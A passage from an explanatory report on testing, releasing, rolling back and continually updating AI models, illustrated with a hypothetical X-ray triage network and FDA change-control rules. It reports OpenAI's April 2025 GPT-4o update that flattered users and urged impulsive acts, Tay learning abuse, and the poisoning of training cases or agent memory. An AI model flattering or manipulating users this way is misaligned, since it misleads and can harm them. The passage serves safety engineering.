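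People adapt to a model too. A radiologist who has used the X-ray model for a year may know that it tends to miss small collapsed lungs near the collarbone, and look there first. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) argues that a more accurate update can make the person and the model perform worse as a team if its errors no longer match what the person has learned to expect.

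The earlier example shows how this could happen. In every 100 images, the old version makes ten mistakes. The new version makes five of the same mistakes and three new ones, eight in total. Suppose radiologists catch 80% of the familiar mistakes and, at first, none of the new ones. They then miss two mistakes per 100 images with the old version and four with the new one (one familiar and three new), even though the new version is more accurate. In this example, the update makes the team worse whenever radiologists catch more than 40% of familiar mistakes and none of the new ones.

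The harm may shrink as radiologists get to know the new version, but frequent updates give them less time to learn. Bansal and colleagues found, in three high-stakes fields, that ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates. They proposed penalising new errors during retraining. A simple version of the idea is:

total loss = average loss on all training images + λ × average loss on those the old version got right

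A larger λ leads to fewer new errors but usually lowers overall accuracy somewhat. Telling radiologists what has changed is easier, but the maker first has to identify the changes by examining the images for which the model's output flipped.

### Releasing a version in stages

A staged release exposes a new version to more of the hospitals' work only after the version passes the previous stage. Each stage can reveal different faults.

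| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Regression tests | Known faults that have returned, and outputs in the wrong format | Faults that nobody thought to test for |
| Shadow operation | Crashes, delays, missing inputs, shifted scores and disagreements with the old version | How doctors respond to the new flags |
| Use at one hospital | Effects on doctors' work, and large losses of sensitivity | Small losses, and problems that arise only at other hospitals |

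Before any of this, the maker numbers the version and records its parameters and configuration, as for a fixed model, along with the training images, labels and code. Without this record, the engineers may not be able to find which change caused a fault or rebuild the previous version. Such records are often poor. For *Zeno*, Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 people who develop or deploy machine-learning systems and found that teams often ran their evaluations inconsistently and with different tools, so records of past performance were fragmented or lost.

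Regression tests are cases with known answers that the maker runs on every version. Ten of the 18 practitioners wrote such test sets. One team checked common typing errors before each release of its voice assistant. Another practitioner complained that the test set had grown so large that progress was very hard if a new version could fail only a handful of tests.

The X-ray maker would have the same trouble with a rule against any negative flips. The example update breaks 24 of the 720 images that the old version got right, so a random sample of 100 of those images would have only a 3% chance of including none of the 24. It would be better to keep a short list of dangerous and obvious cases, such as a completely collapsed lung, that every version must flag, and a longer list on which a radiologist reviews any flips before deciding whether to release the update.

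In *shadow operation*, the new version processes live images, but its outputs do not affect patient care. Technical faults appear within hours. At a disagreement rate of 8%, the two versions would differ on 64 images a month, and radiologists could read those without waiting for the usual labels. Errors that both versions make go undetected until later diagnoses arrive. Shadow operation also can't test whether a busy radiologist will trust the new flags, because nobody sees them.

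The network next uses the new version at one hospital, while the old version keeps running there in shadow for comparison. The hospital takes 200 images a month, about ten of them urgent, so this stage does more to limit harm than to detect it. If sensitivity had fallen to 80%, the hospital would miss one extra patient a month, compared with four if the whole network used the new version.

The staff write down stopping rules before this stage begins. They might return to the old version if the hospital's monthly flags fall below 14 or rise above 42, or if the model misses four or more urgent patients in a month. The second rule would stop a version with 60% sensitivity in about 62% of months and one with 80% sensitivity in only 12%. It would wrongly stop a version still at 90% in about 1% of months. The doctor with the authority to switch the model off should also be able to stop the release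 without statistical proof, since some faults will affect things nobody is measuring.

### When rollback fails

*Rollback* returns the hospitals to an earlier version. The engineers need the old parameters, threshold and supporting software, because nobody has tested the old model with the new image-processing software. Keeping the old version installed makes the switch faster, and the maker should practise the rollback before each release.

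The old version may no longer suit the hospitals. If the maker updated the model because of a new scanner, returning to the old version brings back its poor results on that scanner. If the update fixed a security weakness, rollback restores the weakness. If the fault lies in the queue software or a server, changing the model won't fix it.

Data created since the update can also complicate a rollback. If other software has begun storing and comparing the new version's scores, the old version's scores won't match them. A software agent that keeps notes between tasks may still act on notes the faulty version wrote. Rollback doesn't help patients already harmed, so the network should list the images the faulty version processed and check whether any patient needs follow-up.

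If rollback fails, the network can still switch off the X-ray model. A hospital that had reorganised its staff around the model would find switching it off much harder.

### Updates from a supplier

Suppose the X-ray product also drafts notes for the radiologist using a language model that runs on a supplier's servers. The product's maker never receives the parameter file, so it can't compute a hash to confirm which version produced a note. It also has no say in when the supplier makes changes.

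Suppliers often let customers choose between a pinned version and an alias. A pinned version, or snapshot, is a particular release, often with a date in its name. An alias is a general name, such as "latest", that the supplier can point to a newer release at any time. A customer who uses an alias may get a new model without changing any code, so a safety-related product should pin its version.

A buyer can use a pinned version only until its *retirement date*, when the supplier shuts it off. According to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, in 2023 OpenAI kept its snapshots available for only a few months. These terms can change, so a buyer should get the retirement date of its version in writing and check it regularly.

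Pinning also doesn't cover the *serving software*, which directs requests to servers, divides the calculation among chips and chooses words from the model's list of probabilities. A fault in this software can make a model's answers worse even if its parameters haven't changed. The supplier of a finished product, such as a chatbot or coding assistant, may also change the product's standing instructions and default settings.

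### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

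The update went through four kinds of review before launch:

| Review | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly for direct harm by malicious users | No test for sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |

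Only the expert testers noticed a warning sign, and even they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good scores and a successful user trial, and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial released the model to a small share of users, as in the staged procedure, but it measured ratings, preferences and usage. Training had rewarded the model for pleasing users, so these measures were likely to rise as the fault got worse. A larger trial would only have measured users' approval more precisely. The same mistake could occur with the X-ray network if a new version were judged only on radiologists' satisfaction, because they might like a version that raised fewer flags, including fewer correct ones.

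By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the behaviour was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The old version was available and the rollback went smoothly, but users had been using the faulty version for several days. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle.

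OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements looked good, and announce subtle updates too. OpenAI's account includes no test scores, so outsiders can't judge how strong the warning signs were.

### Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude language models began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the reports to three separate faults in the systems that ran the models.

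The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the system distributed work sent many more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, during the period had at least one message misdirected. Because the system tended to keep a user on the same server, some users were affected much more than others.

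The second fault began on 25 August, with a wrong setting on servers that used one type of chip. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, so English answers could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious errors.

The third came from a repair. In December 2024, engineers found that the serving software sometimes dropped the most probable next word from the model's list, because different parts of the calculation rounded numbers with different precision. They added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix the rounding and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. The workaround had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain models and certain numbers of requests processed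 together, so the same question could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

Anthropic normally ran standard tests, made spot checks and released changes to small groups first. The tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms.

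The engineers corrected or reversed the changes during September. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced on its public status page that it had found the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025). Pinning a version did not protect customers from these faults, and switching to an older model would have helped only if that model ran on unaffected servers. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

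Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described a different set of problems, with three changes made to the programming tool in March and April 2026. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, another contained a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and a third instructed the model to write shorter answers. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by the company's own staff all failed to catch the bug. The instruction about length caused no decline in weeks of internal testing, but a wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The problems did not affect customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface. Anthropic promised longer trial periods, more tests and gradual release for changes that might make the model less capable.

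### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4. They asked each to think step by step and decide whether a number was prime. Accuracy on 1,000 numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The March version wrote out its reasoning, in 638 characters on average, while the June version mostly gave a one-word answer and called almost every number composite. An older model, GPT-3.5, improved from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same period.

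The March and June versions of GPT-4 were tested on the same 50 programming problems. The share of answers that ran and passed as written fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version put quotation marks and other formatting around its code. When the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% in March. The code had improved, but a program that fed GPT-4's answers straight into another system would have broken.

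Many readers took the results as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. A model gets most of its abilities from long and expensive initial training, whereas cheaper fine-tuning can change how it uses them. The first version of the study had also tested only prime numbers, and its code test had not checked whether the code was correct once the extra text was removed. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March version called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite, so the critics concluded that both versions were guessing.

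The figures above come from a revised version of the paper, in which Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers and the cleaned-up code results. The dispute about primes remained, partly because the two groups used different composites. The critics chose numbers with no small factors, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites end in 5 or an even digit. A program that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as GPT-4 in March. The score therefore can't show whether the March version was testing for prime factors, although Chen and colleagues found its reasoning mostly sound in eight answers they read.

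In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, even the study's co-author James Zou said it was very difficult to tell whether the models were getting better or worse in general. The distinction between ability and behaviour may not matter much to a buyer, since a hospital whose software can no longer read the model's answers has a fault whichever of the two changed.

The revised study also reports that GPT-4's accuracy on US medical licensing questions fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

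### What a buyer can do

The contract should require the supplier to give notice before it changes the parameters, standing instructions, default settings or serving software, and to report promptly any fault it discovers. It should also guarantee a minimum period in which the old and new versions are both available, so that the buyer can run them side by side. Large suppliers may refuse these terms to a small customer. The buyer then has to rely more on its own tests, or choose a model it can run on its own servers, where it would control the updates but also have to find the serving faults itself.

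The buyer should build a private test set from its own work. For the notes on X-rays, the set might contain 500 anonymised cases, with the facts each note must mention, the claims it must not contain, and the format the hospital's software requires. Running the test sends the questions to the supplier, so the buyer should keep the answers to itself and have the contract forbid the supplier from training on the questions.

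The first step is to run the set at least twice on the same version, to learn how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Chen and colleagues did this with opinion questions. Repeating the test changed 2.8% of answers from the March version of GPT-3.5 and 7.0% from the June version, whereas 27% changed between the two versions. Without the repeats, they could not have judged how much of the 27% was due to the update.

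After that the buyer reruns the set on a schedule, perhaps weekly, and whenever the supplier announces a change. Scheduled runs can find large unannounced changes but will miss a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a fault spoils half of the answers it affects. If it affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's first fault did at the start, the score on the 500 cases falls by 0.4 points, which is too little to notice when chance gives a standard error of about 1.3 points at 90% accuracy. If it affects 16%, the score falls by eight points. Staff who use the notes may notice the smaller fault first, so they need an easy way to report a bad note.

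Finally, the buyer needs a plan for when the supplier retires the version it uses or an update makes the model unusable. Cabrera and colleagues describe a speech-training company that had to move from Google's speech-to-text service to Amazon's because, after an update, Google's no longer detected filler words such as "um", which the company's product needed to detect. Switching is easier if the buyer has already run its test set on a second supplier's model.

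A careful migration might take the X-ray network more than five months: a week for the private tests, two months of shadow operation, two more months for the last diagnoses to arrive and a month of use at one hospital. If the supplier gave three months' notice, the network would have to skip some of these steps or go without the drafted notes until it had finished them. Going without would be safer because radiologists can write their own notes, and the hospitals should keep enough staff time available for this.

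## Assuring a model that keeps learning in operation

Every test described so far needs a version of the model that stays the same long enough to test, and an X-ray model that updates itself every night never has one. According to the FAA, developers of such systems can build safety assurance either into the setting where the system operates or into the learning process.

Martin Haimerl spells out how much this asks in his chapter of a collection edited by Christ and Quint (2020), *Artificial Intelligence Research Impact on Key Industries*. The maker would have to show that the model responds validly and predictably whatever training data it receives, wherever hospitals use it and however it adjusts to them, even if some of the data are faulty. Nobody can test every possible sequence of cases, so the maker has to restrict the learning until the claim becomes manageable. For the X-ray model,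 the restrictions might look like this:

| What the maker has to settle | Example rule |
|---|---|
| Which cases may teach the model | Images from tested scanners, with a diagnosis confirmed by CT or by two radiologists |
| How far the model may move | Only a correction to the scores, which may turn a score of 30% into anything from 20% to 42% |
| How fast it may move | One change a month, covering at most a quarter of that range |
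| What stops it | A CUSUM above 4, an abnormal number of flags or a decision by the radiology lead restores the original settings |

Testing the learning process requires many separate runs. A year of nightly learning at one hospital is a single trial, however many images it includes. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such years end with a sensitivity below 85%, the maker would need 59 trials without a failure, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. The network's four hospitals would need almost 15 years to complete them. Simulations on archived images are faster, but 59 reshufflings of one archive all contain the same scanners and diseases, so they can't replace 59 trials under different future conditions.

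### Training an idle copy

One way to avoid the problem is to let the model learn where it can't affect patients. The hospitals run two copies. The live copy reads the images with fixed parameters, while the training copy learns from newly labelled cases. From time to time a program freezes the training copy and compares the two on cases that neither has trained on. If the training copy passes, it replaces the live one. Only frozen versions read patients' images, so the product is in effect a periodically updated model with an automatic test.

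Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, apply this idea to models that help control machines. Their method has three steps:

1. *Detect a change.* For each new measurement, the program calculates the gradient, the direction in which training would push the model's parameters. While the model fits the machine, these pushes roughly cancel out. A consistent push in one direction suggests that the relation between inputs and outputs has changed.
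2. *Train a small addition.* The program leaves the original weights alone and trains a low-rank correction, which is the product of two narrow tables of numbers. A layer with 1,000 × 1,000 weights has a million parameters, but a correction of rank 4 has only 8,000.
3. *Test the result.* The program records the errors of the old and new versions at the same moments and repeatedly resamples the differences, to see whether the improvement could be due to chance. It resamples blocks of consecutive measurements, because neighbouring measurements resemble each other and don't count as independent evidence.

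The researchers tested the method on a simulated system with abrupt changes and on a simulation of metal 3D printing in which the material's properties changed gradually. Predictions improved in the periods they examined after each adaptation. In the printing simulation, the controller also followed its target more closely and broke its operating limits less than with the alternatives they tested. The researchers acknowledge a trade-off between responding quickly and predicting reliably. They did not test the method on a physical machine.

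The guarantee is only as good as the test, which depends on how quickly labels arrive. A printer's sensors can show almost at once whether a prediction was right. Comparing two versions of the X-ray network with a five-point margin requires at least 99 positive cases. If these come from images that arrive after the idle copy is frozen, collecting them takes two and a half months and the last labels take another two. Every further attempt gives a bad copy another chance to pass, so the program needs an error budget like the ones for ordinary updates. A comparison on recent cases alone can miss forgetting, so the test should include some older cases.

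### Learning only a few numbers

Another approach is to let the live model learn, but only by adjusting a few parameters. In logistic recalibration, the software keeps the original model and corrects its predicted risks with the calibration line described earlier, adjusting only the intercept a and the slope b. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, for example, a predicted risk of 20% becomes 29%. As *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* explains, this doesn't change the order in which the model ranks patients. Recalibration could correct for a scanner update that lowers every score, but it couldn't teach the X-ray model to recognise an unfamiliar disease. More flexible corrections can do more, but *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* warns that they may overfit, and considers any correction that reorders patients a fundamental change to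 the model.

*Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) presents a version that updates after every patient and has a mathematical guarantee. The software starts with a probability distribution centred on the initial values of a and b. When it receives a patient's outcome, it uses Bayes' theorem to shift the distribution towards values that would have predicted that outcome better. The wider the starting distribution, the faster the model can change.

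The guarantee concerns the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If an event occurs after a prediction of 90%, the loss is 0.11. After a prediction of 10%, it is 2.30. The researchers define two kinds of *regret*:

Type I regret = average loss with updating − average loss of the original model

Type II regret = average loss with updating − average loss of the best corrections chosen in hindsight

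Negative values count as zero. Type I regret measures the harm from updating too eagerly, and Type II regret measures the harm from updating too little. A model that never changes has no Type I regret but may have high Type II regret. The researchers proved limits on both, and a developer can choose the starting distribution to keep Type I regret below a set margin. In most of their experiments, the margin was 5% of the original model's loss.

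The proof makes no assumptions about how the data change, so it covers even drift that the model itself causes. It does require the software to be able to return to the original model. In the most ambitious version, the software combines the original with a second model that engineers keep retraining:

log-odds = a + b₁ × original model's score + b₂ × retrained model's score

If the retrained model gets worse, the software can reduce b₂ to zero and rely on the original again.

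The guarantee has some important gaps for a hospital. It limits only the average loss over the whole period, so the average can stay within the limit despite a few bad months. It doesn't guarantee a minimum sensitivity, which depends on where scores fall relative to the flagging threshold. The basic procedure also assumes that each outcome arrives before the next patient, but outcomes for the X-ray network would arrive about 1,600 images late.

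In simulations with 500 patients, recalibration reduced a calibration error index, on which zero is perfect, from 0.83 to 0.27. A variant designed for occasional shifts in the data reduced it to 0.24. The researchers then replayed 108,002 hospital admissions from 2012 to 2020, of which 2,756 involved chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Combining the original model with one retrained every 270 admissions raised the average AUROC from 0.904 to 0.924. But the original had trained on only 2,500 admissions, 92 of them with the disease. Some of the gain probably came from having more data, which ordinary yearly releases would also have used.

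### Certified regions

A maker who wants to adjust more than a handful of numbers can try to prove that a range of parameter values is safe. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate an interval for every parameter, such that any combination of values within the intervals meets a performance requirement. The model can then learn from any data by any method. If an update takes a parameter outside its interval, the program moves it back to the nearest allowed value, a step called projection.

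A tiny model shows how the proof works. Suppose an image has two features, with values 0.8 and 0.5, and the model gives them weights of 1.0 and −0.4. The score is 1.0 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60, and the model flags anything above 0.45. If each weight may move up or down by 0.1, the lowest possible score is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.47, so the model will flag this image whatever it learns within those limits. If each weight may move by 0.2, the lowest score is 0.34, which is below the threshold, so flagging is no longer guaranteed. For a neural network, the program calculates lower and upper bounds at every layer for each test image, and searches for the largest weight intervals that still meet the requirement.

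The test images are only a sample, so the proof needs a safety margin. If δ is the highest acceptable miss rate, N the number of positive cases and β the accepted risk of error, then:

worst miss rate on the sample ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

For the X-ray model, δ is 15% and β is 5%. With 283 positive cases the margin is 7.3 points, so the worst parameters in the region could miss at most 15 − 7.3 = 7.7% of them. The model misses about 10%, so the maker couldn't certify even its current parameters. With 600 cases, or 15 months of data, the current parameters would just qualify, but the model would have no room to learn. With 1,200, the worst allowed parameters could miss 11.5%, about 1.5 points more than the current ones do. A formula designed for right-or-wrong results would need fewer cases. The maker should also certify the region on different images from those used to choose it.

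The guarantee covers only images like those in the certification set. If a hospital introduces a new scanner, the model should remain acceptable on images from the old scanners, but nothing ensures that it will work on images from the new one or learn to, because even a model that is never updated satisfies the definition.

The experiments show how much a certified region can restrict learning. In one, a network learned to recognise two handwritten digits and then had to learn two more without leaving its certified region. Its accuracy on the second pair was only 20%. When the researchers used a sample of the second pair to choose which parameters to leave free, and froze the other 82.5%, accuracy rose to 73%, although results varied widely between runs. The hospitals could do something similar if they had sample images from a scanner they planned to buy, but not for a disease that nobody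 had foreseen.

The bounds also become looser in deeper networks, so the early layers may have almost no freedom to change. In the tests on photographs and text, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues updated only a final layer on top of a frozen network. In those tests, the method often performed about as well as standard ways of preventing forgetting. It is also the only one of these designs that can guarantee in advance that no sequence of updates will break the certified requirement.

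### A fixed check on the output

The safeguards above restrict what a model learns. A maker can instead restrict what the model's outputs can do by adding a separate, fixed program that can override them.

For X-rays, the simplest check is to keep the original model running and flag an image if either model flags it. The learning model can then add flags but never remove any, so sensitivity can't fall below that of the original on the same images. Suppose a new scanner has reduced the original's sensitivity to 84%, so it misses 6.4 of 40 urgent cases a month. If the learning model finds half of those, sensitivity rises to 92%. If it learns false patterns, the hospitals lose only the time spent on extra false alarms, and a cap of one added flag a day would limit these to about 30 a month.

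This works because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed patient. A controller that can do harm in both directions, such as an insulin pump, needs an upper and a lower limit and a safe fallback. The switch also has to happen early enough for the fallback to work. A backup driving program that can handle any bend at 50 miles per hour doesn't help if the learning program enters the bend at 80. The maker therefore has to test the fallback from the worst situations the check allows, and keep testing it, because a fixed check goes out of date like any other fixed model.

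### Learning from outcomes the model has changed

In the earlier hospital example, early appointments cut readmissions among 100 flagged patients from 50 to 20. If the model keeps learning from these outcomes, its estimate for such patients falls from 50% towards 20%. Suppose the nurses call only patients with a predicted risk above 30%. Once the estimate drops below that, the calls stop, readmissions rise, and the estimate climbs again.

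The estimate may end up staying around 30%, with nurses calling about two-thirds of these patients. Thirty in 100 then return, as predicted, so a calibration check finds no problem. But if the nurses had called everyone, only 20 in 100 would have returned.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, used data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two health systems to simulate what happens when a hospital retrains a model, introduces one model after another, or uses two at the same time. According to HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023), retraining reduced a mortality model's specificity by 9% to 39%, and no updating method maintained performance in every situation. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) adds that models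 can impair each other as well as themselves. For example, a model that helps doctors prevent kidney injury changes the patients whose data are used to train a mortality model. The size of the effect in a real hospital would depend on how often doctors act on the predictions and how well the treatment works, both of which a simulation has to assume.

Haimerl describes a subtler version in intensive care. Staff notice that a patient is deteriorating and give a drug early, and a monitoring model learns to recognise the body's reaction to the drug instead of the deterioration. Staff later come to rely on the model and wait for its alarm before giving the drug, so there is no reaction to detect and the alarm does not sound.

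The maker can reduce these problems by recording who received treatment and training the model to predict what would happen without treatment. This training can use the same weighting as monitoring and has the same difficulties. EU law also adds duties on feedback loops. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking the people affected by model predictions. Without such a record, nobody can later separate the outcomes that the predictions altered from the others.

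### Corrupted training cases

A model that learns in use can learn from incorrect data and from people trying to mislead it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in March 2016, is a well-known example. Users sent it racist and abusive messages, it began posting similar ones, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Some of the worst posts came from a feature that let users make Tay repeat their words, so it isn't clear how much of the behaviour it had learned.

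Hospital models are less exposed to input from strangers, but frequent updates give each case more influence. One wrong label hardly matters among the 480 or so new positives in a yearly release of the X-ray model. A nightly update has only one or two positives, so a single wrong label could be half of what the model learns that night about urgent cases. A faulty template in the reporting software can mislabel cases and do the same damage as an attacker.

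The maker can accept training cases only from known sources, limit the effect of any one case or source, and keep a trusted test set that outsiders can't influence. The maker also needs to limit the model's total distance from the original, not just each night's change, because someone could push the model a little in the same direction every night, much as bio-creep accumulates over many small updates. A certified region provides that limit, since the proof doesn't depend on where the training data came from.

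### Different models at different hospitals

If each hospital's copy learns separately, evidence from one becomes less and less relevant to the others. Each hospital has ten positive cases a month, so a paired comparison that takes two and a half months across the whole network takes ten months at a single hospital.

Staff have to adapt as well. Haimerl points out that people get used to how an alarm behaves, and someone who moves from another hospital may misjudge a local version that has developed differently. Better alarms can lead to worse care if staff start to rely on them and watch patients less closely. An automatic test that checks only the alarm rates would miss both effects. ISO 62366, a usability standard for medical devices, requires the final user evaluation to cover the final version or an equivalent one, but a model that keeps learning has no final version.

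Some local variation is useful, as the very different alert thresholds for Epic's sepsis model in Michigan and Georgia showed. The X-ray network could share one model and let each hospital adjust only a correction to the scores. It could then compare the four corrections every month, each just a small set of numbers, and investigate any hospital whose correction moved away from the others.

### Reconstructing the model after an accident

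When a patient dies after waiting in the ordinary queue, investigators need the exact version of the model that processed her image. Saving every version takes little storage. If the X-ray model has 20 million parameters of four bytes each, a copy takes up 80 megabytes, and a year of nightly copies about 29 gigabytes. The log also has to record which copy processed each image, and the threshold and software in use at the time.

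A maker that saves only the starting parameters and the training cases may not be able to recreate the model by repeating the training. Small rounding differences between processors can grow over thousands of updates and produce a different model.

Investigators can't tell from even a perfect copy which training cases caused the error. Haimerl notes that engineers can correct a bug in conventional software, but a fault hidden in the data or the learned parameters has no obvious fix, and changing them by hand may have side effects. The hospitals can restore an earlier copy, but because labels arrive two months late, the newest copy with a full set of results will be about sixty versions old.

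### Systems already in use

Systems that learn in use tend to learn very little, see the results quickly, or make mistakes that are easy to undo.

Some automated insulin pumps do the first two. A sensor reports the user's glucose every few minutes, the pump adjusts the dose, and its software periodically revises its estimate of how much insulin that person needs. The software caps the dose and returns to a preset or reduced rate when sensor readings are missing. The glucose readings show within hours whether the dose was about right. Chen and colleagues explain that conventional industrial controllers often use compact models that standard formulas can update efficiently, whereas a large neural network is much harder to update safely from a short stream of measurements.

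Email filters that learn from users' reports of junk mail have looser limits on what they learn, but a wrongly filtered message usually just goes to another folder. Large language models also learn from user ratings, though not necessarily while in operation. For example, OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update as a separate version, so the company could roll it back.

The field has less experience with ambitious systems than the number of publications suggests. Chen and colleagues, in their review of digital twins, cite a survey in which fewer than 10% of studies demonstrated a feedback loop from the computer model to the physical system.

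### Agents that keep notes

Suppose a software agent built on a language model drafts the X-ray notes and stores every correction a radiologist makes, so it can look up similar cases later. The hash of its parameter file would still match the one from the test, even after the agent had stored 1,000 corrections, some of them contradictory.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a memory test should check whether stored experience improves what an agent does, and not only whether the agent can recall it. The proposed method runs the same tasks with the accumulated memory and with the memory reset:

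effect of memory at time t = performance with memory − performance after a reset

If the agent scores 90% on a set of test cases with its memory and 86% without it, the memory adds four percentage points. If it scores 83% with the memory and 86% without it three months later, the memory has become harmful, and the hospital would do better to clear it.

The proposal calls for tests over a sequence of experiences, because one test on the first day can't show how the memory will develop. For the X-ray notes, the hospital could check three things:

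- *Retention.* After hundreds of later corrections, does the agent still apply an early one?
- *Adaptation.* If the hospital changes its report format, does the agent stop using the old one?
- *Transfer.* Do corrections to chest X-ray notes help or harm notes on other images?

If the agent fails to apply an early correction, the hospital can check, in order, whether the correction is still stored, whether the search finds it, whether the agent uses it, and whether using it improves the note. The search is a likely cause because, as the store grows, an old correction can rank too low in the results to reach the agent, even though it is still stored.

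Stored text is easier to control than learned parameters. The hospital can read a note, trace its source, restore an earlier version or delete it, while knowledge spread over millions of parameters is hard to find and remove. But a false or malicious note can affect every later case that retrieves it, so the hospital should decide who may write to the memory and save a dated copy of the memory with each test result. Testing also takes more work than for a fixed model, because each saved memory needs its own runs and the same corrections in a different order may produce a different memory.

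### When learning in use is worth the risk

The best argument for letting a model learn in operation is that conditions can change faster than its maker can issue releases, as they did during the pandemic. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* examined models that predict whether hospital patients with COVID-19 will survive for 28 days. After every 500 patients, a program checked the model against the latest 2,000 and updated it if the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded three percentage points. For the main model, every updating method reduced the calibration error by about ten points compared with no updating, and the methods had similar AUROCs. Adjusting only the intercept worked almost as well as adjusting both intercept and slope.

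That is a large benefit, but it doesn't show that the updates had to be automatic. The comparison was with a model that nobody updated, as in Feng and colleagues' replay of hospital admissions. A statistician could check a change to one or two numbers in a day, and a hospital that updated its model this way might have got most of the improvement.

A model also can't learn faster than its labels arrive. If the X-ray network installs a new scanner in March, even nightly learning can't correct for it until the first diagnoses come back in May. Sending the scanner's images to the ordinary queue protects patients from the first day. The case for learning in use is much stronger for a metal printer or an insulin pump, which gets its results within seconds or hours and may need to adjust before an engineer could look at the data.

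Haimerl recommends that a medical device start out locked. The maker would use the first years to learn how technical measures such as alarm rates relate to patient outcomes, and would later seek approval for automatic updating as a separate feature with its own evidence. His argument rests on scenarios, not data, but the X-ray network could follow the advice with little effort. It could let a copy learn for a year without going live, and compare the versions the program would have installed with those that people would have approved.

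## Medical devices and changes approved in advance

A maker that launches the X-ray model with fixed parameters will probably want to improve it after a year or two. In the United States, the maker can ask the FDA to approve such improvements before they exist by filing a plan that specifies what may change, how the maker will test each new version and what result that version must achieve.

### From the 2019 proposal to the current guidance

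The FDA judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. If a later change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker generally has to file another submission. Applied strictly, this rule could require twelve submissions a year for an X-ray model retrained monthly and one a day for a model that learns every night.

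In its 2019 discussion paper, the FDA acknowledged that the traditional system was not designed for adaptive software. The AI products it had authorised until then were typically locked. The agency proposed letting makers submit two extra documents with their first application, one describing how the algorithm might change and the other how they would make those changes safely. It had already tried something similar with some genetic sequencing tests, but it warned that the full scheme might need new legislation.

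Congress provided that legislation on 29 December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A maker with an approved *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) can make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), on 4 December 2024. The current text dates from 18 August 2025, according to the FDA's *Recent Final Medical Device Guidance Documents*.

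The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) keeps the same three parts as the 2024 version. The details below are from the December 2024 text, so a maker preparing a plan now should check them against the 2025 version. Unlike section 515C, the guidance is not binding.

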